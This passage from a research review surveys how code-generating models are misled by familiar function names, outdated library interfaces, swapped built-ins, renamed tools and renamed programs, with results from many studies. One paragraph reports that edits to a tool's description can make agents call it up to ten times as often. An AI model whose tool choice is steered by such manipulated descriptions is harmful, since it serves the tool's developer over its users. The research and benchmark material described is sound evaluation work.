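For ndonnx, documentation doubled the share of programs that passed, but it also doubled the share that ran and gave a wrong result. Among the programs that ran, about 23% failed a test with or without documentation. Some of these silent failures will be ordinary logic mistakes unrelated to the library. Models also occasionally solved a task in plain Python, so some of the successes don't involve the library either.

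Larger models also scored below 50%, even with documentation. Documentation raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 28% to 49% on ndonnx and from 36% to 44% on numba-cuda. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 27% to 38% on ndonnx and from 30% to 39% on numba-cuda. Because Zhang and colleagues chose older models so that the libraries would be unfamiliar, the scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. A current coding agent would also run its program and correct many of the mistakes that produce error messages.

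With documentation, the small models rarely called functions that don't exist. Such calls fell from 26% to under 2% of their calls to ndonnx, and from 8% to 2% for numba-cuda. The models were also told that the functions listed in the prompt were all the task required, which would have discouraged them from calling others. Yet their programs used only about half of the required functions.

In two of the failures on ndonnx, the prompt contained the facts DeepSeek-Coder needed. One task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. According to the documentation, `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one input in the library's own array format, and `ndonnx.asarray` converts other data to that format. DeepSeek-Coder called `multiply` without converting anything, and the program stopped. The other task was to replace the results of divisions by zero. The documentation included `ndonnx.where(cond,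 a, b)`, which picks from `a` where a condition is true and from `b` elsewhere. The model called it with only the condition, and the program stopped because `a` and `b` were missing.

Both calls would be valid in NumPy, a much better-known array library that has functions with the same names. Its `multiply` accepts ordinary lists and numbers, and its `where` accepts a condition alone. The model may therefore have followed NumPy instead of the documentation. Zhang and colleagues say only that it omitted a conversion in one case and misread the parameters in the other.

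The study also gave the models exactly the right documentation, which a real tool would have to find. Its three search methods found between 4% and 23% of the functions that a task required. Irrelevant documentation can also make results worse. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 85% of a set of ordinary Python exercises on its own, but 53% when one of these methods added numba-cuda documentation to the prompt. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B had to check whether the keys of a dictionary (a Python lookup table) were all lower case or all upper case. Its prompt contained an irrelevant numba-cuda function, and it wrote a program for a graphics processor that failed every test.

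Zhang and colleagues conclude that models need practice with a library as well as its documentation. They had each model generate practice tasks from the documentation, discarded the faulty ones and trained the model on the rest. On numba-cuda, this training raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 16% to 36%. Documentation alone raised it to 25%, and both together raised it to 38%. *Learning from Execution* (2026) also found many failures, including wrong calls and invented functions, when models had all the documentation they needed. It attributes these failures to models starting from scratch on every task when they only read the documentation.

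### Changed interfaces

When a library's interface (the functions and parameters that other programs use) changes, a model may have detailed but outdated knowledge of it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy, from versions released after December 2023. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each model received a brief description of the change, either alone or with the full documentation, and had to write a short example that used the changed function correctly.

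With the description alone, 75% of the examples made some attempt to use the change, and 43% of those ran. Documentation raised these averages to 93% and 66%. Over all 2,970 attempts, the share that both used the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. The results with documentation depended on the type of change:

| Type of change | Number | Used the change | Of those, ran |
|---|---|---|---|
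| Old function replaced by another | 45 | 95% | 77% |
| Name, parameters or result changed | 128 | 87% | 58% |
| New function added | 97 | 97% | 64% |

Models did worst when an existing function changed. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar call conflicts most strongly with what the model has learned. The most common failure to adopt such a change (43% of cases) was using the right function but ignoring the change to its parameters. Asking the model to reason first and then check its own code against the documentation raised the share of runnable examples from 66% to about 74%.

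The study can't show how often the code ran without crashing but was wrong, because it counts an example as correct if the code uses the change and runs. A program that called the right function but relied on a wrong assumption about what it returns would count as a success unless it crashed.

Libraries for building applications around language models change especially fast. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 programs that models had written for LangChain, AutoGen and similar libraries. In 84 of them, they found faults in the import statements, the lines that load libraries. Of the 228 faults, 93 were wrong locations for something that exists, and only 28 were references to something that doesn't exist. For example, LangChain's `ChatOpenAI` had moved from `langchain.chat_models` to `langchain_openai`,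 so a model that used the old location had the right name but an outdated location.

Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that looks up current documentation, writes the program and checks its imports. They tested it on 300 further tasks. With GPT-5, the most successful of the five models, library faults fell from 168 to 104. Inventions fell from 28 to 11 and outdated imports from 49 to 31, while wrong locations fell only from 35 to 31. The share of programs counted as correct, meaning that they compiled and met the requirements for using their libraries, rose from 81% to 85%. The researchers did not test whether the programs did what the tasks asked.

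### Which errors come from names

Ashik and colleagues connect one type of error directly to names. NumPy 2.0 added a function called `unique_values`. GPT-4o mini had its documentation and instructions to use it, but wrote this instead:

```
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name, `unique_values`, for a variable and called the older function `unique` instead. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models fall back on what they learned in training when a new function resembles an old one in name or purpose. The result is the same in this example because the array contains only whole numbers. But `unique` normally merges repeated missing values (NaN, "not a number") into one, while `unique_values` keeps them all, so on other data the substitution could change a count without raising an error.

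Resemblance can also affect smaller details, such as the options passed to a function. For SciPy's new function `cubature`, which calculates integrals, GPT-4o mini supplied the option `genz-malek`. Ashik and colleagues class this as an invention, but it differs by one letter from `genz-malik`, an option SciPy does have.

Names can also lead a model to choose a real function that does the wrong job. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) hid function names in real programs and asked three older models to fill them in. They then classified samples of the answers that differed from the original. In Python, depending on the model, 29% to 41% of these were functions that don't exist, and 24% to 30% were real functions that didn't suit the task. Most of the others were acceptable alternatives.

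One of the unsuitable functions appeared in a program for finding the point farthest from another. The program needed the length of a vector, but the model used NumPy's `np.abs`, which returns the absolute value of each element. For the vector (−3, 4), it returns (3, 4), but the length is 5. The mistake is understandable because mathematicians use the same bars for vector length and absolute value, and `np.abs` does return 5 for the complex number −3 + 4i. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the error to a misunderstanding of the function's purpose and did not test whether its name caused the error.

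Many errors have causes other than guessing from a function's name. Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify the failures that remained under their best prompt, and its labels matched their own in 45 of 50 cases. In 195 examples, the model that wrote the code did not adopt the library change. It ignored the instructions in 42% of these, used only the old function in 16% and mixed old and new in 12%. Another 781 examples used the change but did not run. Wrong parameters accounted for 27% of these, and false assumptions about a function's behaviour, such as the type of result it returns, for 16%. Nearly half (48%) were unrelated to the change, and most of those were syntax errors.

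These categories describe what went wrong in the code, but the cause is often uncertain. A model that calls `np.unique` may be following a similar name, or it may have seen that function thousands of times. Renaming the functions would distinguish these causes, but none of these studies did so. A researcher could give `where` and `multiply` anonymous names throughout ndonnx and its documentation, then repeat the tasks. If models then followed the documentation more closely, the familiar names had been misleading them. If they did worse, the names had helped on balance.

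### What static analysis catches and misses

Static analysis tools look for library errors without running the program. Two common ones for Python, Mypy and Pyright, check whether functions exist and receive the right types of data. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on programs that six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote for three sets of library tasks. Between 8% and 40% of the programs used library features that don't exist, counting calls that gave a function the wrong type of data. Depending on the model and the tasks, the tools detected 14% to 85% of these errors and 16% to 70% of all errors.

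Static type checkers sometimes flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. In a sample of programs written for the DS-1000 tasks, Mypy or Pyright flagged 57% of the faulty ones but gave the right reason for only 38%. False alarms are also common. When Pyright checked GPT-4's programs for the same tasks, it flagged 62% of the faulty ones, but half of all the programs it flagged were correct.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also judged by hand which errors an ideal static tool could catch, and estimated 48.5% to 77% across the three sets of tasks. Such a tool would miss some errors partly because descriptions of a library often leave out information it needs. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` can pick from a simple list but not from an array of pairs, and the descriptions that Mypy and Pyright use don't record this difference. Types can also change as a program runs. In pandas, selecting one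 column of a table gives a different type of object from selecting two. Other errors depend on the data, which a static tool doesn't have access to. In two of the three sets, more than a third of the apparent inventions arose because the task was vague about its input or output.

Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the programs that had stopped with an error, together with the error messages, and asked it to repair them. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 77% to 85%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 48% to 49%. Returning the error message to a model, as Willison recommends, had mostly produced programs that ran but gave a wrong result. Such programs rose from 29% to 36% of the total for GPT-4, and from 41% to 68% for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Adding the output of Mypy or Pyright to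 the prompt did not help o3-mini produce more correct programs on DS-1000.

Static analysis helps least when a function keeps its name, parameters and types but changes its behaviour. Python's built-in `sum` became more accurate in version 3.12, so `sum([0.1] * 10)`, which used to give 0.9999999999999999, now gives 1.0. Neither Mypy nor Pyright would report a problem, but in an accounting program that compares new totals with stored ones, the two may no longer match.

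*Accepted but Wrong* includes the change to `sum` among its quiet breakages. In that study, checks on a program's results let few wrong repairs through once they included one unusual input based on the library's release note. The repairs were chosen from fragments that the researchers had written, so the rate may differ for code that a model writes freely. For `shopdata`, a suitable input would be two copies of the same order with different dates, which would show which copy `remove_duplicates` keeps.

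## Familiar names given new meanings: swapped Python built-ins and masked tool names

A model that uses a changed library function in the old way may have had too little information about the new one. That explanation fails when a line in the prompt states the new meaning. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built such a test by swapping two of Python's built-in functions. Their simplest example begins like this:

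```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` displays things and `print` counts them. The text in quotation marks is a docstring, a short description of the function. The model's task is code continuation, which here means writing the rest of the function. These are the two obvious candidates:

```
    len(print(x))    # correct
    print(len(x))    # incorrect
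```

Python evaluates the inner call first. If `x` is "pear", the correct line counts four letters and then displays 4. The incorrect line displays "pear" and then stops with an error, because the display call returns `None`, which has no length.

### Scoring the swap test

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from 559 Python projects on GitHub. For each one, they picked two built-in functions that it used and added a line at the top that swapped their names. Because of the swap, the original body became the incorrect answer, and the correct answer was the same body with the two names exchanged throughout.

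The models did not have to write anything. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to successive tokens gives the probability of a whole function body. The researchers compared the two bodies using a loss, which is lower when the model favours the correct one:

loss = −ln( P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(incorrect)) )

A model that assigns equal probability to the correct and incorrect bodies scores about 0.69, while one that assigns the incorrect body 99 times the probability of the correct one scores about 4.6.

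All 31 models favoured the incorrect body every time, so their accuracy was zero, but the loss still measures how strong the preference was. The table gives the correlation between model size and loss, on logarithmic scales. A value near 1 means larger models were more confident in the wrong answer.

| Model family | Models | Parameters (billions) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.97 |
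| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.94 |
| OPT (Meta) | 6 | 0.125 to 13 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi (Salesforce) | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono (Salesforce) | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 5 | 0.08 to 11 | 0.01 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 2 | 12 and 175 | −1.00 |

Researchers call this pattern, in which larger models do worse, inverse scaling. It was clear in the three families trained mainly on ordinary text, and weak or absent in the others. The Codex correlation means little, since two points always give a perfect correlation. The CodeGen-mono models, which had extra training on Python, did worse than the CodeGen-multi models they were based on.

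Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested swaps of functions that were not built in, but only on the four GPT-3 models. The larger models again did worse, though the preference for the wrong answer was weaker than with built-ins. This would make sense if more familiar names are harder to reinterpret.

Memorisation may also help explain the trend. The incorrect answer was always the original code, taken from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity), so the models may have seen it word for word in training, and larger models tend to memorise more. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because chat models also failed on `print_len`, which the researchers wrote themselves.

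A model might also assign the incorrect version a higher probability because it predicts that programmers will get a confusing swap wrong. The researchers therefore asked four chat models which of the two versions of each program was more likely to be correct. They asked twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models 10% to 18%.

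### Knowing about the swap and using it

Missing information can't explain wrong answers on the swap test, because the prompt contains everything needed for the right one. In one conversation, GPT-4 completed `print_len` with `print(len(x))`. When asked about the first line, it correctly explained that `print` now held the built-in `len` and `len` held the built-in `print`. It then changed its answer to `len(x)`, which displays `x` rather than its length. It gave the correct answer, `len(print(x))`, only after another question. GPT-3.5 also explained the swap correctly but never found the right answer.

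However, a model might have trouble keeping track of any swap, even one between unfamiliar names. The test has no version in which the model must follow an equally new rule for a name it has never seen.

The test was also run on old models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists it as an example. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the exact test on models from 2025 or 2026, but closely related tests exist.

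*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares familiar symbols given new meanings with unfamiliar symbols. Models were given short programs in a small version of C, along with formal rules for what every symbol does, and had to work out the final values of the variables. The variables had random names, which gave no help. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, the operators and keywords were characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. Operators are not identifiers, since the language supplies them, but swapping them creates the same conflict between a familiar meaning and a new one.

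The table shows the percentage of 162 programs that each model got right:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Most models did much worse with swapped symbols than with invented ones, even though both versions required them to follow new rules. The invented symbols also made the programs longer in tokens, which should have made the task harder. A separate multiple-choice test showed that most models could match the formal rules to English descriptions, so they could read the notation.

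Gemini 2.5 Pro almost overcame the problem on short programs, but on randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, its score fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 49% with invented symbols and 26% with swapped ones. The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. QwQ 32B got 71% of the short swapped programs right with the notation used for the table, but 7% with a more detailed notation.

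Some newer models do well on a similar task in English. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning. The questions came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The swap test follows the same competition's format. GPT-6-astra used the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. The strongest models can evidently set aside a familiar meaning when a short prompt redefines a word, but these questions contain no code, so they don't show whether the same models would keep track of a swap through a long program.

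Later text can also weaken a new meaning that the prompt gives a word. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 870 pairs of words. In their illustration, after an instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the model tends to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse before the unfinished sentence makes "mouse" the more likely completion again. Comments in a program might have a similar effect, because they use words in their ordinary sense, but the study did not include code.

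### Shadowed names in real programs

One objection to the swap test is that no sensible programmer swaps `len` and `print`, so a model that ignores the possibility will almost never make a mistake because of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues reply that popular libraries do redefine built-in names, but don't say how often.

Milder cases are easy to find. A local function or variable hides a built-in function of the same name, which programmers call shadowing. An import can do the same:

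```
print(sum(range(5), -1))    # displays 9
from numpy import *
print(sum(range(5), -1))    # displays 10
```

The numbers in `range(5)` are 0 to 4, which add up to 10. Python's built-in `sum` treats −1 as a starting total, so the result is 9. The second line imports NumPy's functions, including another `sum`, which treats −1 as the direction in which to add up an array. The same call then gives 10, and neither call causes an error.

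In real shadowing of this kind, unlike in the swap test, the new function usually does something close to what the name suggests, so a model that ignores the change will often be right. When the model is wrong, the program may keep running, whereas confusing `len` with `print` tends to cause an immediate error. The swap test may therefore overestimate how often the problem occurs and provide little evidence of how hard it is to notice.

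*Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents that wrote code with XLB, a library for simulating fluids. The agents repeatedly mishandled a variable called `omega`, using it before defining it or giving it the wrong type of value. Renaming the variable to `freq_val` helped after explicit instructions, such as one saying that `omega` must be a float (a number with a decimal point), had failed. The researchers suspected that the agents took `omega` for a global variable, available everywhere, because the name appears so often in XLB. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the result is consistent with the name causing the errors.

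In a large program, the line that changes a name's meaning may be in a file that the model has not read. The swap test doesn't cover this situation, but Wu and Xiao studied it with English words rather than code. They invented special vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked questions without giving the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions wrong when a common word had a special meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

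Repeating the questions was a poor way to catch these errors. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question ten more times and took the most common answer. For common words with special meanings, 65% of the original errors remained. Giving the model the real definitions raised its accuracy on all the questions from 70% to 97%, but asking it to write its own definitions first raised it only to 71%. If code behaves similarly, a model needs to see the import to interpret `sum` correctly in a program, and more reasoning about the name will not help much.

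### Choosing a tool by its name

Agents also depend on names when they use tools, such as functions that send an email or look up an exchange rate. The model receives each tool's name, parameters and description, and decides which tools to call. It normally can't see their code, so it has to treat each tool as a function with brief documentation but no visible definition.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen et al., 2024) argues that small models rely too heavily on function and parameter names. A model might learn in training that `fetch_data` reads from a database, and later choose a tool with that name even though its description mentions an outside service. It might also give `timeout` as a number of seconds when the description asks for text such as "10s". Lin and colleagues tested a small model, xLAM-1B-fc, on tools whose function and parameter names they replaced with random strings. Its score dropped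 sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the necessary information.

Their remedy, function masking, hides the names during training. A made-up tool might look like this before and after:

```
fetch_data(source, timeout=10)
    Gets records from an outside service.
    timeout: seconds to wait

xK4q(bR7, m2Vz)
    Gets records from an outside service.
    m2Vz: seconds to wait, default 37
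```

Masking replaces the names of the function and its parameters with random strings. It also randomizes default values and moves them into the descriptions. The correct answer in the training example changes to match, so the model has to output a random name such as `xK4q` and can rely only on the description to choose it. In ordinary use, the trained model is given the real names.

Lin and colleagues trained five models in this way, using 60,000 existing examples and 7,500 new ones in which no tool was suitable and the model had to decline. The table shows average scores out of 100 on five sets of tasks. The scores reflect both the choice of tool and the values supplied to it. The table includes the xLAM models for comparison because their developers started from the same DeepSeek-Coder models and used the same 60,000 examples without masking.

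| Starting model | Before training | xLAM | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20 | 67 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 53 | – | 66 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42 | – | 71 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60 | – | 76 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models can't be due to masking, since xLAM's training helped almost as much without it. The difference between the last two columns is more informative, but it also includes the effect of the 7,500 extra examples. That difference varied between tasks. On Nexus Raven, the larger DeepSeek-Coder model scored 83 with Hammer's training and 58 with xLAM's, but on both API-Bank sets it scored slightly lower with Hammer's.

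In another experiment, Lin and colleagues varied only the share of masked examples. They trained Qwen2 1.5B on one collection of tools, Seal-Tools, and tested it on new tasks from that collection and on API-Bank. With more masking, the model learned the Seal-Tools tasks more slowly but did better on API-Bank. So names are useful as long as the new tools are named in the same way as the old ones.

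### Renaming tools for current models

Much stronger models still make more mistakes when tools have unexpected names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took about 1,000 requests and changed the name of the correct tool while leaving its description word for word the same. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, still with the description "Send an email to a recipient". In other versions they reworded the description but kept the name, or added unsuitable tools with similar names. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool:

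| Model | Original list | New name | New description | Similar names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

For every model, changing a tool's name caused more errors than changing its description. Some of the added errors may come from losing a helpful clue, because `msg_dispatch` is vaguer than `send_email`. Extended reasoning, which the models did not use, might also have reduced the errors, as it seems to have done for swapped operators.

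Qi and colleagues measured how strongly six older open models expected a particular tool by removing the list of tools and asking each model ten times which one it would call. They then gave each model a list in which the tool it most expected had a new name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tool for 18% of the requests where its expectation had been weakest and 79% of those where it had been strongest. When the list matched its expectations, its error rate stayed around 5%.

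Qi and colleagues tested five existing methods for improving tool use on two small models. All five reduced errors when the tools had their original names but increased them when the tools were renamed. One method, Gorilla, cut Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original tool lists but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% on the renamed ones. Hammer's masking was not among the five. Qi and colleagues' own method detects when the model's expectation conflicts with the tool list, then makes the model give more weight to the names and descriptions in the list. It reduced the average error rate across all the versions by 23.6 percentage points.

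Names seem to matter less when several tools would do the job equally well. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave models groups of five interchangeable tools and measured how scrambling parts of the list changed the models' choices. Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters moved about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices from one tool to another. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. This is compatible with the findings of Qi and colleagues, because scrambling every name gives no tool an advantage, while they renamed only the correct tool and left the others with ordinary names.

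Teaching models to rely on descriptions, as Hammer does, is also risky, because a tool's description doesn't have to match what the tool does. A developer who wants to attract more calls can change the description without changing the code. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often.

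## Predicting the output of renamed programs

Output prediction is a stricter test of name bias than tool choice. A model choosing a tool has good reason to use its name, because it can't see the tool's code. In output prediction, the model sees a complete program and an input and must predict the output without running the program. The prompt contains everything that determines the output, and the names don't affect what the program returns.

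Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, mention a function that adds up numbers but has the name `compute_max`. It might look like this:

```
def compute_max(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total

print(compute_max([2, 5, 3]))
```

The program prints 10. A model that answers 5 has probably relied on the function's name. If the function had the accurate name `compute_sum`, a model that used only the name would also answer 10, so researchers compare scores before and after renaming.

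A model may score lower after renaming because a false name misled it, because it lost a true name that had helped it, because it failed to recognise a program it had memorised, or because it mixed up strange names. The lower score alone does not show which of these happened.

### Four ways to rename a program

Le and colleagues tried four kinds of new name, which help to separate these causes: anonymous names; misleading names, such as `compute_max`; lookalike names made of similar characters, such as `lI1lI` and `lIl1I`; and unrelated names from other fields, such as `adrenaline_fd` for a variable that has nothing to do with medicine.

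The programs came from two public collections. ClassEval contains Python classes that resemble ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. Le and colleagues kept only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each model predicted each output five times. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

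| Programs and model | Original | Anonymous | Lookalike | Unrelated | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
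| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered the score in all but one of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick with anonymous names on ClassEval, where the score rose by 2.3 points, equivalent to less than one program out of 37.

Lookalike names lowered scores more than misleading names in six of the eight rows. Across the four models, the average drop on LiveCodeBench was 14 points for lookalike names and 3 for misleading names, and on ClassEval it was 9 and 4. If the main problem were that models rely on what names suggest, misleading names should lower scores the most, since they replace a true suggestion with a false one. But a misleading name is still an ordinary word that looks different from the names around it, so a model can follow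 it from line to line. Lookalike names suggest nothing about behaviour, so much of the loss they cause is probably due to difficulty in telling symbols apart.

In the two rows that go the other way, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder on ClassEval, the difference is 3.6 points each, or little more than one program. Counting the wrong answers that match the misleading name, such as 5 in the example above, would measure the name's influence more directly, but Le and colleagues report only how many answers were right.

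### Summaries without names

Renaming has a larger effect when the task is to say what a program is for. GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper when its names included `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. After renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned the game. Across ClassEval, GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 86.2 to 66.4, Qwen3-Coder's from 87.2 to 72.1 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7.

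These drops are larger than most of the drops in output prediction, but they are weaker evidence of a fault. A program's operations may not reveal its purpose, so a reader without the names loses information, and a line-by-line description of a grid can be accurate. GPT-4o was also the grader, so it graded its own summaries along with the others.

Renaming affected summaries of LiveCodeBench functions much less, with GPT-4o's score falling only from 73.4 to 70.1. Le and colleagues point out that contest programs use very short variable names, with a median of about two characters against eight in ClassEval, and that their algorithms are often recognisable from the structure alone. Yet in output prediction, three of the four kinds of renaming hurt performance more on LiveCodeBench than on ClassEval. Losing the meaning of the names can hardly explain this, because a variable called `n` suggests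 little about what a program does.

### Old answers to new inputs

Another possible reason is memory. Contest problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen a program and its expected output in training. Le and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write new inputs for which the correct output differed from the benchmark's. They discarded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, because a wrong answer could easily match the old output by chance. Suppose a benchmark includes the call `compute_max([2, 5, 3])`, which returns 10, and the new input is `[4, 4, 1]`, for which the correct output is 9. A model that still answers 10 has probably recalled the old test.

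Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output for 9 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with lookalike names and 3 with misleading ones. GPT-4o also showed a strong effect on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output there and did so only twice on ClassEval. Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names cue models to retrieve memorised pairs of code and output.

The counts are small, but they fit that explanation, and they suggest that benchmark scores on well-known programs are somewhat too high. Lost recall explains the main results less well. For Llama 4 Maverick, misleading names reduced recall more than lookalike names did, yet they lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 5 points, compared with 24 for lookalike names. If lost recall were the main cause, misleading names should have lowered accuracy more. However, the test may underestimate recall, because a new input removes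 one cue even when the names stay the same.

Le and colleagues released their renamed programs as a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf. Averaged over the four kinds of name, the models scored between 2 and 7 points lower on its harder programs than on the originals. The separate scores are more useful because the average combines difficulty with lookalike symbols and reliance on false names. Since the renamed programs are public, later models may be trained on them. A tester can reduce that risk by generating new names and inputs each time.

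### The name of the function

Some of the effect seems to come from function names. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang et al., 2025) replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with anonymous ones and tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Their scores fell by an average of 8.2 points on 479 LiveCodeBench questions, but by only 2.4 points on 800 questions from CRUXEval, a collection of short functions written by the model Code Llama. Every CRUXEval function is already named `f`, so renaming the function removed no information.

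Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to this, but the two collections also differ in other ways. LiveCodeBench contains longer programs that people wrote for well-known problems, so its function names may describe the behaviour, trigger a memorised solution, or both. Several of the highest-scoring models lost the most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74% to 57% and DeepSeek V3 from 68% to 51%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 45% to 44%. Renaming the functions alone, and then the variables alone, would show how much each contributes.

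Misleading function names may also explain a result that seems to contradict the earlier one about lookalikes. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small models 20 short programs in Python and JavaScript. (The first author is not the Le of *When Names Disappear*.) Only two of the models got more than a quarter of the original programs right, both of them trained to reason before answering:

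| Model | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |

Misleading names lowered these models' accuracy considerably, while meaningless names had almost no effect. The programs came from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), in which people lost only about 2 points with either kind of name. Every version except the misleading one calls the function `myFunct`, so meaningless renaming removed only the smaller clues, while misleading renaming added a false description of the whole function. Most of the drop from misleading names was in JavaScript, where the DeepSeek model fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. There were only ten programs in each language, so a few difficult ones could account for much of that difference.

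### The same score with different mistakes

A model's average score can stay the same after renaming even though many of its answers change. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each program had up to two altered copies, with at most one change in each. In the renamed copies, a variable such as `arr` became a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench. The last column counts the programs that the model got right in at least one version, original or renamed.

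| Model | Original | Renamed | Right in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 62% | 83% |
| SemCoder | 48% | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41% | 35% | 57% |
| CodeGemma | 39% | 34% | 52% |
| GraniteCode | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| Mistral | 32% | 32% | 40% |

Renaming did not change Qwen2.5-Coder's average score, but for 21% of the programs the model was wrong with the original names and right in a renamed copy. Other answers must have changed from right to wrong, or the average would have risen.

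Extra attempts alone would raise the last column somewhat, since a model that guesses will sometimes be right. SemCoder's result is the most convincing because it had only one attempt at each version, whereas four of the other models could try again after a wrong answer. SemCoder was also set to always choose the most probable token, so repeating an identical prompt should normally give the same answer.

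Predictions also change when edits leave the names alone. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska turned comparisons around, writing `0 == n % 2` for `n % 2 == 0`, the share of programs that SemCoder got right in at least one version rose from 48% to 67%. Many of its predictions were apparently so uncertain that any small edit could change them. The researchers also read the models' explanations on LiveCodeBench and found faulty reasoning behind 13% of Qwen2.5-Coder's correct answers and 61% of Llama 3.2's.

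### Models that reason before answering

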